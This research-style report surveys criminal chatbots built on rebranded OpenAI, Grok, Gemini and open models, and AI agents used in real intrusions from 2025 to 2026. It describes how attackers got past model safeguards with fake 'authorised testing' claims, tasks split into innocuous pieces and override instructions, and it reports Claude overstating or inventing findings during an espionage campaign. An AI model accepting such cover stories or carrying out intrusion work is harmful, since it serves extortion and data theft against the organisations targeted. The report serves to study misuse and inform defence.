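Criminal chatbots are easier to study than cloned voices because their sellers advertise them and researchers can buy access to examine them. Investigators trying to identify the program that cloned a voice have to work backwards from a recording, if there is one.

Criminal chatbots work much like ChatGPT, but sellers advertise them on criminal forums and dark web markets as tools for writing what mainstream chatbots refuse to write. This is mostly malicious code, phishing emails (which trick people into giving up passwords or money) and web pages for scams. Some sellers claim to have built their own model. Training a good one costs far more than they are likely to earn, so buyers usually get somebody else's model with a new name and a way around its safeguards.

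### The models behind seven services

The best early evidence comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study presented at the USENIX Security conference. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 advertised criminal chatbots. These came from 11 sellers and described 14 services. The researchers obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They identified the model behind seven services.

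| Service | Price | Underlying model | Main evidence | Code requests that produced code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Hosting page | 5% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Classifier | 67% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI davinci-003 | Source code | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI davinci-002 | Source code | 52% |
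| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI davinci-003 | Classifier | 65% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Classifier | 21% |

Six of the seven ran on OpenAI's hosted models. FreedomGPT ran on an altered version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

The identifications for EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT are less certain than the others. For these, the researchers trained a classifier to tell which of six candidate models had written a chatbot's answers. In tests its precision and recall were both 0.87, but it could only pick one of those six, so it would have mislabelled a service that used any other model. Other evidence supported its results. For example, DarkGPT's chat page named davinci-003, and EscapeGPT's network traffic mentioned GPT-3.5.

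The researchers also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can build a custom chatbot on an existing model. Of these, 174 used GPT-3.5, 16 used models from Anthropic, six used GPT-4 and two used Pygmalion-13B, an open model. Together, the paid services and free projects used eight different models.

The projects are weaker evidence of crime than the paid services. Lin and colleagues counted a project if its public description looked suspicious and it gave at least one usable answer in three tries at a malicious request. Some of the people who made and used these chatbots may just have wanted a chatbot without rules. The two sites also decided which models to offer, so the small share of open models partly reflects that choice.

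Very few projects used GPT-4, although it had been OpenAI's best model since March 2023. Lin and colleagues suggest GPT-3.5 was popular because it had no limit on the number of requests and people had already published many ways around its refusals. The early market therefore depended on OpenAI's servers, but mostly for models weaker than GPT-4.

### Closed models that the researchers call "uncensored"

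Nobody outside OpenAI could download davinci-002 or davinci-003, but Lin and colleagues class both as "uncensored", meaning that they would produce harmful content without intentional filtering. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed requests straight to these models without having to trick them into answering. Of the six services that used OpenAI's models, three used closed models with few safeguards and three used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests.

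The last column of the table suggests that this training had some effect. All three davinci services produced code that compiled for more than half of requests. The GPT-3.5 services ranged from 5% to 67%, probably because some sellers were much better than others at getting around refusals. Refusals seem to have made XXXGPT nearly useless for writing code, but they did not stop EscapeGPT.

When OpenAI retired both davinci models on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. But the three services had been on sale for months by then, and OpenAI was retiring old models rather than acting against criminals. FreedomGPT, which used Llama 2, was still running that March, and Meta could not have withdrawn the model from it in the same way.

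The open models of 2023 were also worse at most of this work, so sellers who wanted satisfied customers had good reason to use OpenAI's. When Lin and colleagues tested the models directly, 17% of Luna's answers to code requests compiled, compared with 47% for Pygmalion-13B and more than half for each of OpenAI's davinci models. Neither Luna nor Pygmalion-13B produced a working scam page.

### What buyers got for their money

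Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a system for call centres, and received 50. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked when the researchers ran them against a copy of the vulnerable software. Many made no attempt to exploit the flaws, and some only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven of 39 attempts worked against a training program deliberately built with simple weaknesses.

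The chatbots' phishing emails were readable but not very convincing. The researchers showed 83 American adults a mix of emails and asked which were phishing. Participants spotted 78% of those written by the criminal chatbots and 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, but they also wrongly flagged nearly two in five genuine emails. For scam websites, the figures were 73% for the chatbots' pages and 58% for the ordinary ones.

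The gap may be due to what the emails asked for rather than bad writing. About 77% of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or a similar action, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones, which more often invited the reader to open a document or get in touch. The researchers took their requests from the sellers' advertisements, and a fraudster who asked for a subtler approach might have done better. Participants also saw no sender addresses or links, which often reveal phishing.

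Lin and colleagues looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks and found none. No one had reported the chatbots' code to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and none of the 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages the researchers examined was similar enough to the chatbots' output to count as a match. But a chatbot words its answer differently each time, so this search could easily have missed real use.

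The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum members made similar complaints about the first two. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, backed out after the researchers asked too many questions about how well it worked. The models behind several of the best-known products are therefore unidentified, and some of those products may never have existed as advertised.

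### WormGPT and its $28,000

WormGPT made this market famous. According to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks, WormGPT's creator announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it that June. It cost roughly €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs identified the person behind it, and its makers shut it down the same day, complaining of too much publicity.

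Simonovich reports that WormGPT was based on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. GPT-J was far behind the best models of 2023. If this is right, the most notorious criminal chatbot was built on an old open model, while most of the competitors that researchers could examine used OpenAI's models. But Simonovich doesn't explain how anyone determined that WormGPT used GPT-J, and Lin and colleagues couldn't check because they never got access to WormGPT.

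The researchers traced some of WormGPT's revenue. Two cryptocurrency addresses it used received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is a decent income for a few weeks, but trivial compared with the cost of developing a leading model. It is unclear what the customers received. Payments continued for five weeks after the announced closure, and the researchers themselves paid and got nothing, so some of the revenue may have come from cheating would-be fraudsters.

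### Grok, Mixtral and Gemini under other names

After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers used its name for unrelated products. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, these are usually assembled from open-source models and other tools. Simonovich got access to two of them, which sellers had advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Customers used both through the messaging app Telegram, where the older product's channel had about 7,500 members.

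The 2025 product's responses identified its underlying model as Grok. Simonovich also extracted its hidden instructions and concluded that the seller was sending requests to xAI's hosted service, with added text to get past the service's safeguards. The 2024 product's instructions mentioned Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and its responses included technical details consistent with Mixtral's design.

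Chatbots are often wrong about which model they are, so the product's own answer would be poor evidence by itself. The instructions and technical details are stronger evidence that it was Mixtral, but they don't show how the seller was running the model. Mixtral's weights are open, but companies also offer it as a hosted service, and the seller could have used either.

OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the two products as having already caused harm. Simonovich got them to write phishing emails and a password-stealing script in tests, but did not identify any victims.

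There is better evidence for Xanthorox, a chatbot first announced in October 2024 and advertised on dark web forums from February 2025. A subscription cost $300 a month. Its developer said it used custom models on dedicated servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He also said it was for legitimate security research, and he promoted it openly on GitHub and YouTube.

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro bought access to Xanthorox and tested it. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* (Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo) reports that it wrote effective, well-explained malicious code but could not reach the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws. The researchers also noticed that much of the text in its instructions was meant to override safeguards, which is strange for a model its owner supposedly controls completely. When they asked what it was,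 it answered that it was Gemini Pro, which only Google hosts.

Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that Xanthorox relied on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, joined with open-source software, and that Google had disabled the accounts and projects it identified. Xanthorox is the most firmly identified of the later products because Google hosted the model and could check its own records. The version of Gemini is less certain. Sancho and colleagues inferred that it was Gemini Pro 1.0, an early version, from a technical figure the chatbot gave about itself.

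Secretly running on Google's servers limited what Xanthorox's seller could offer. Its terms forbade customers to create phishing sites, and Sancho and colleagues at Trend Micro suspect that it lacked web access because browsing malicious sites might have drawn Google's attention. They think sellers accept such limits because models that run locally still can't match the big companies' services for quality and cost. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly writes that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and fall back on mature ones such as Gemini. Google can see misuse of Gemini much better than misuse of a model on a private server, which could bias its view, but Trend Micro reached the same view from outside Google.

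### Other people's servers and accounts

A criminal can use an open model without owning a computer that can run it. Many people run open models with a free program called Ollama, which by default accepts requests only from the same machine. If the machine's owner changes one setting without adding other protection, anyone on the internet can use the model at the owner's expense.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such machines with Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet. Their study, *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The most common models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 families, mostly in sizes that fit on ordinary hardware. These are much less capable than the leading hosted models.

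At least 201 of the machines, about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher because the scan captured only some machines' instructions. The count is weak evidence of crime, since people also remove safeguards for role-play and other legal purposes, and the study measured which machines were exposed, not how people used them.

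*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how the company Pillar Security used decoy AI servers to observe people looking for exposed systems. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, though the number of people involved may be much smaller because one attacker can start many sessions. The researchers also traced a supply chain in which some people found and tested vulnerable systems and others sold access to them.

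Criminals also steal access to commercial models, as Storm-2139 did from Microsoft's customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service at the account holder's expense. In May 2026 it reported that state-backed and criminal groups were pooling large numbers of accounts and routing requests through intermediaries, which hides the individual users and makes bans less effective.

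Thieves also steal access to open models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found that they had added DeepSeek-V3 to their targets within days of its release. Its weights are open, but it is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, so using a stolen account can be easier than downloading and running it.

### Have sellers moved to open models?

The known cases do not show a clear move from hosted to open models since 2023. In 2023, six of the seven services with an identified model used OpenAI models, and the seventh, WormGPT, reportedly used an open model. Of the three later products with an identified model, one used Grok, one used Gemini among other commercial services, and one used Mixtral. Three products are too few to establish a trend, especially since researchers picked them for novelty or notoriety.

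More recently, SecurityBrief Asia reported, in its coverage of Google's research from September 2026, that attackers use both commercial and open-weight models. Sophos found several open-source tools among those that criminals advertised in 2026, but it did not check the sellers' claims, and an open-source tool can still send its requests to a closed model.

No later study seems to have bought services across the market and identified their models, as Lin and colleagues did. Even a good one would miss part of any shift to open models, because many of the criminals who switched would have stopped buying these services. Someone who can set up an open model has little reason to pay $300 a month for a chatbot, and someone skilled enough to direct AI agents against a network can use a model directly.

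## Computer intrusions run with AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Criminal chatbots gave buyers text, so the buyer still had to run the code, work out why it failed and ask for another version. An AI agent can take over those steps. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, which the model uses to choose the next command. A criminal can set a goal, such as finding a company's customer records, and leave most of the work to the agent.

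Running an intrusion takes a much more capable model than writing a passable phishing email, because an intrusion has many steps and errors compound. If an attack needs 50 consecutive steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about once in 200 tries. At 98% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. This calculation overstates the difficulty because real agents can notice a failed step and try something else, though weak models are bad at noticing. The model also has to make sense of an unfamiliar network and keep track of its findings for hours or days.

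### Seventeen organisations in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool for programmers that lets Anthropic's hosted Claude models run commands on the user's computer. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

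A criminal told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during the break-ins, disguised malware and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

OODA Loop reports that Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what might previously have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. The number of victims makes this plausible, but Anthropic doesn't estimate what this criminal could have done without Claude, or disclose whether anyone paid. The prompts and ransom notes in its report are simulated, so outsiders can't judge the originals.

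### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published a report on the operation in November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

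The group built a framework that ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each one small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The group's operators also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing a program to exploit it and exploring the victim's network, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes the company as saying that each campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

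Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the pace and volume of requests and patterns of activity. The figure measures labour and is a poor guide to how much each contribution mattered. People chose the targets, built the framework, and decided when to break in and what to take. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, an article about a later attack, cites researchers' objection that the supposedly autonomous 2025 campaign still needed significant human work.

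Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders had little to check because the November report names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that security companies often publish so that others can look for the same intruder. Anthropic knows what is in its own logs, but it also sells the model. The story both embarrasses the company and advertises Claude's abilities, so it is hard to say which way the company's interests would bias the account.

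### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This edition includes technical traces for several cases. The attackers in all of the computer intrusions it describes used Anthropic's hosted Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

| Attackers | What they targeted or took | What Claude added |
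|---|---|---|
| Russian spies, linked to the state group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; email from at least eight | Rebuilt malware automatically when security products detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another company | Did nearly all the work in a theft of login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
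| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations; student data and citizens' records | Searched for unknown software flaws, with more than a dozen possible finds in one month |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; later, attacks on about 30 AI companies | Ran reconnaissance and break-in attempts in parallel, some without supervision |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political and related targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Helped exploit an undocumented flaw and build a site for exposing people's personal data |

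There is some outside support for the case of the Russian spies, who compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Microsoft had published a report on that method in July. Anthropic is the main source for most of the other cases. It also chose the most notable cases it had, so they don't show what an ordinary criminal gains from using Claude.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is the hacktivist, a single person who broke into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. But most of the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Agents made it easier to try these against many victims at once. Anthropic adds that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy did not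 always mean more harm.

### Logs that attackers left behind

Other researchers have studied files that attackers accidentally exposed online, and their findings don't depend on what a model's owner chooses to publish.

Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, collected prompt histories and other files from attackers who used AI, and published its analysis in August 2026. The attackers used "mostly closed AI models", according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Safeguards did little to stop them, and many of the attackers simply claimed to have permission. One operator, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. It scanned 9,180 machines and collected data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

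Talos found that how much AI helped attackers depended largely on the skill they already had. Experts used it to build systems that found previously unknown flaws, while novices got tools that worked, though not well, and struggled to improve or repair them.

That seems to conflict with a study by Anthropic of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Just over two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users stood out for how they orchestrated AI, and no longer for their technical skill. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because getting several agents to work together for days is itself a skill that many novices lack.

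The security company CrowdStrike examined servers that four previously unreported hacking groups had left open. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's account of the findings, which cover attacks between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine healthcare, using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One agent directed the attack and another carried it out. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8, which it accessed through an intermediary in China. The other two groups, which worked in Russian and Indonesian, were less skilled but each compromised several targets. CrowdStrike's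 Adam Meyers said the attackers exploited no new flaws. They used AI to quickly find preventable weaknesses in many places, and people still did some of the early probing.

Two smaller cases also involve several hosted models. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes captured logs in which an attacker gave vague instructions to Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and left them to plan the details. The security company Gambit found that, in a breach of Mexican government systems, Claude at first resisted the hacker's requests and flagged them as malicious, but the hacker eventually got past its safeguards. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* adds that the hacker turned to ChatGPT after running into problems with Claude or when they needed more information for the attack.

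### LAMEHUG and the attacks with open models

Attackers have also used open-weight models, though the best-known early example used the model for much simpler work. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LAMEHUG, malware that it linked to the Russian state group APT28, also called Fancy Bear. According to VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, LAMEHUG queried Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 to help it survey the victim's computer and collect documents. The model wrote short commands for tasks that the malware's developers had already chosen. It did not have to plan a break-in or recover from a failed one, and a programmer could have written the same commands into the malware in advance.

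LAMEHUG reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so an outside company was handling its requests.

A 2026 case comes closer to an attack run by an agent on an open model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes, an open-source agent framework. The agent looked for promising flaws, found possible targets and tried to break in without further instructions. In one stage, it took a list of 25,209 systems in China, sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three that were running vulnerable software versions.

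None of the agent's break-in attempts worked. The attacker had more success by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 attributes the agent's failures to the targets' settings and says that less well-configured systems would have been vulnerable, so the failures can't all be blamed on DeepSeek's model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that Unit 42 was more worried by the attacker's steady improvements than by the results.

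The attacker had also set up Claude Code and Codex. Unit 42 thinks the attacker preferred DeepSeek because it had few safety controls, while the Western companies' controls probably made their models less useful for autonomous attacks. OpenAI provided some evidence for this by confirming that its systems had refused requests and had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. However, the attacker seems to have used Claude only to test connections, so there is no sign that Claude refused anything.

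As with LAMEHUG, this attacker used an open model through a hosted service, here DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek could see the requests, but the public learned of them because Unit 42 found the attacker's files, which the agent had accidentally put online.

Governments also use DeepSeek's models in attacks. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

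### The Taiwan intrusion and its unknown model

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a four-day attack on an Asian government. Up to eight AI agents worked in parallel, compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records (Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*). They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency. Dream did not name the country, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

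Nobody has publicly identified the model the attackers used, as the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out. CyberScoop describes the models as open-source. Dream recovered the structure around the model, which used the open-source frameworks Hermes and OpenClaw, but these can also run on a hosted model. If the attackers did use open weights, this case would be the strongest evidence so far that attackers no longer need a leading company's service for serious intrusions.

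The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as authorised testing. This does not show whether they used a frontier service or an open model, because many open models are also trained to refuse harmful requests.

According to Virtual Uncle, a technology site, Google disclosed in 2026 that a criminal group had used AI agents to find an unknown software flaw and build a working exploit, which Google caught before the group could use it. The site says that Google's report named OpenClaw, but this again leaves the model unidentified.

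### Do attackers need these services, or do we just see them?

Nearly all the large intrusions in which the model was identified involved Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, so its reports would look much the same even if most attackers used other models.

The exposed servers are better evidence, and CrowdStrike found mostly Claude on them. If attackers mainly used open models and the model's owner caught only those using Claude, the servers should have shown mostly open models.

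Four groups are a small sample, though, and all four were careless enough to leave their files in public. Talos' evidence is also biased. Much of it came from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini logs, so it isn't very surprising that the models found were mostly closed.

Attackers' behaviour also suggests that they value the hosted models. They invent cover stories, pay intermediaries and steal API keys to use Claude, although they could download an open model for free. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

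But attackers may have reasons besides capability for going to this trouble. Stolen keys spare the thief the cost of hardware and make the attack look like the legitimate owner's activity. Claude Code is also a finished product that many programmers already know from ordinary work, so an attacker might choose it over a similarly capable open model just because it takes less setup.

These attackers also generally used models less capable than the best available. CrowdStrike found older versions in almost every case, which Meyers linked to cost. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. Its two 2025 reports don't specify which version of Claude the attackers used. The evidence therefore suggests that attackers used a leading company's services, but not necessarily the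 first model capable of the work.

Investigators would have to choose cases by victim, not by AI tool, to tell whether Claude leads because attackers need hosted models or because use of those models is more visible. A company that responds to break-ins could record every model it finds when it recovers an attacker's machine, including models stored on that machine. Open models should be far more common in those records than in the AI companies' reports if visibility explains Claude's lead, and about as common if attackers need the hosted models.

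It would also help to know what attackers do after an AI company bans them. If they switch to an open model and keep breaking into organisations at the same rate, they didn't need the service they lost. Talos saw one person abandon a model that refused a task and finish it with an uncensored version, but one task is little evidence of how a whole campaign would go. AI companies and security firms could follow more of these cases together, because the company knows when it closed an account and the security firm may still be able to see the attacks.

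## Comparing the cases: reporting gaps, safeguards and training compute

Researchers who study sexual deepfakes count downloads and forum posts, those who study fraud count complaints, and those who study intrusions count what attackers left on exposed servers. These figures can't be added together or ranked. Comparison would be easier with a single collection of cases that covered every kind of harm and named the model used in each case. Three large reviews have collected cases across many harms, but none publishes a count by model.

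### What the incident reviews count

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other Google groups, found the cases with keyword searches and a tool that scans news sites, blogs and social media. Two researchers then labelled the tactics in each report. Nearly nine in ten cases involved someone using a model's ordinary abilities, usually with little technical skill. The rest were attacks on the models themselves, almost all by researchers demonstrating a weakness. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), to make money from products or services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%).

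The researchers recorded the tool used when a report made it clear, but they break their results down by tactic, medium and goal. A count by model would have been skewed anyway, because their search terms include ten model names, most of them hosted services such as Claude and Midjourney and none of them a voice cloner.

Press coverage is also a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. The review links only three uses of a tactic to cyberattacks. An article about a nudify service counts as one case, no matter how many customers the service has.

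In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) identified 499 incidents involving generative AI in two public databases whose editors check each entry. Two researchers coded each incident for the medium, the people harmed, the type of harm and what had gone wrong. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. It was the most common problem in every medium except text, where invented facts were the most common. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves.

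Only 13 of the 499 incidents are coded as involving failed safeguards. Perhaps most of the people who did harm used tools with few safeguards, or perhaps news reports seldom mention safeguards. The coding does not record which model was used, but Li and colleagues, citing three sources, say that whenever they knew which tool had produced nudified pictures, it ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

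*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest review, covering 9,001 incidents of all kinds from January 2016 to early September 2026. A language model did most of the coding, and it agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100. The review records which company provided or deployed each system, but the company's name doesn't show whether the model's weights were open. Google, for example, hosts Gemini and publishes the weights of Gemma. The review also compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Public knowledge of incidents therefore depends heavily on journalists, researchers and victims, who often can't see which model someone used.

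*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists "implicated system" among the fields in the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections. But the database's entry for a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in 2023 names the developer only as "image generation technology developers". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a reporting form with fields for the model's name, version and release date. These details would show which model someone used and how old it was, if the person filling in the form knew them.

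MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. The higher share could reflect more misuse, more users or more interest from journalists. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adjusts incident counts for reporting delays and public attention, which it measures with Google search data, and divides them by an estimate of how much people use the technology. For deepfakes, it bases this estimate on how many users have bookmarked major open-source projects on GitHub. The method may help track deepfakes over time, but it can't compare open models with hosted ones because the estimate leaves out hosted services.

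The only counts of misuse by model come from studies of single harms, such as Lin and colleagues' study of criminal chatbots and Cui and colleagues' study of one 4chan board. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) discusses another approach, reading the descriptions of "uncensored" language models on sharing sites. These descriptions can include the model that each uncensored one was derived from, but they cover only what people have published, so researchers can't tell from them which models criminals run.

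### How detection bias can reverse a ranking

Suppose people misuse hosted services 100 times and models on private computers 400 times. Suppose also that investigators learn of 50% of the hosted misuse, because the companies keep logs, but only 5% of the private misuse.

| | Hosted services | Private models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual misuses | 100 | 400 |
| Chance that a misuse enters the record | 50% | 5% |
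| Recorded misuses | 50 | 20 |
| Share of actual misuse | 20% | 80% |
| Share of recorded misuse | 71% | 29% |

Hosted services cause 20% of the harm but seem to cause 71%. This discrepancy can arise without anyone lying or miscounting, and collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't fix it.

The recorded ratio of hosted to private misuse equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. Here the true ratio is 1 to 4 and hosted misuse is ten times as likely to enter the record, so the recorded ratio is 10 to 4. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but the same rule shows how large a bias would have to be to overturn a finding. If nine in ten recorded intrusions involved hosted models, the true split would be even only if investigators were nine times as likely to learn of a hosted case as a private one.

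The gap is probably large, because hosted services keep logs and can also put watermarks or other labels in their output. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users of an open model can remove them. A picture from a hosted service may therefore be easier to trace, even after it has left the company's servers.

Some uses of open models are more visible than others, though. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between running a model on one's own machine, on rented general-purpose servers and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. The company running such a platform knows which models its customers use and could cooperate with the models' developers. The LAMEHUG malware sent its requests to an open model through such a platform.

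Even for hosted services, the public sees only the misuse that a company detects and decides to report. Anthropic chose the 832 banned accounts in its study of cyber misuse because it had enough detail about them, so the study leaves out accounts that Anthropic banned early or knew little about.

For some harms the bias is reversed, so no single correction would work for every harm. Anyone can count the Stable Diffusion add-ons on Civitai, but only OpenAI can search the logs of its image generators.

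### The cases side by side

For each case, the table below shows which model people used, how it ranked in its medium at the time of the misuse, whether its weights were open and what safeguards it had. The last column rates only how well the evidence identifies the model.

| Case | Model | Rank at the time | Weights | Safeguards | Evidence on origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake images of adults, from 2022 | Mostly Stable Diffusion, later also Flux | Near the best at release, often old when used | Open | Filter that users could remove | Good for one forum, poor for nudify apps |
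| Deepfake videos of adults, 2025–26 | Mostly Wan | Somewhat behind the best | Open | Some filtering of training data | Good for one forum |
| Taylor Swift images, 2024 | DALL-E 3 in Microsoft Designer | Among the best | Closed | Filters with loopholes | Fair: messages in the group behind the images |
| Grok on X, 2025–26 | Aurora | Unclear | Closed | Weak until January 2026 | Very good: Grok's account posted the images |
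| AI CSAM on dark web forums | Modified open models | Behind the best | Open | Users remove them | Fair: offenders' own discussions |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | ElevenLabs | Among the best | Closed | Payment, and bans after reports | Good: the maker named it |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Very poor |
| Criminal chatbots, 2023 | Mostly GPT-3.5 and older OpenAI models | Behind GPT-4 | Mostly closed | From almost none to trained refusals | Good for seven services |
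| WormGPT, 2023 | Reportedly GPT-J | Far behind | Open | Unclear | Poor |
| Intrusions with AI agents, 2025–26 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Strong, but seldom the best | Mostly closed | Refusals, monitoring and bans | Good for single cases, skewed overall |
| Intrusion in Taiwan, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly open | Refusals that the attackers got around | Poor |

Counting the open and closed rows is a poor way to compare them, because the rows differ widely in scale. One covers a single phone message sent to several thousand people, and another covers years of abuse with tens of thousands of custom models. The mix of rows also depends on which cases somebody managed to trace.

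Some cases involve more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people it investigates may use different models at different stages of their work, so a company that finds that its model was used in a case may be looking at only one of several. The forum users who asked mainstream chatbots for help setting up open image generators are another example.

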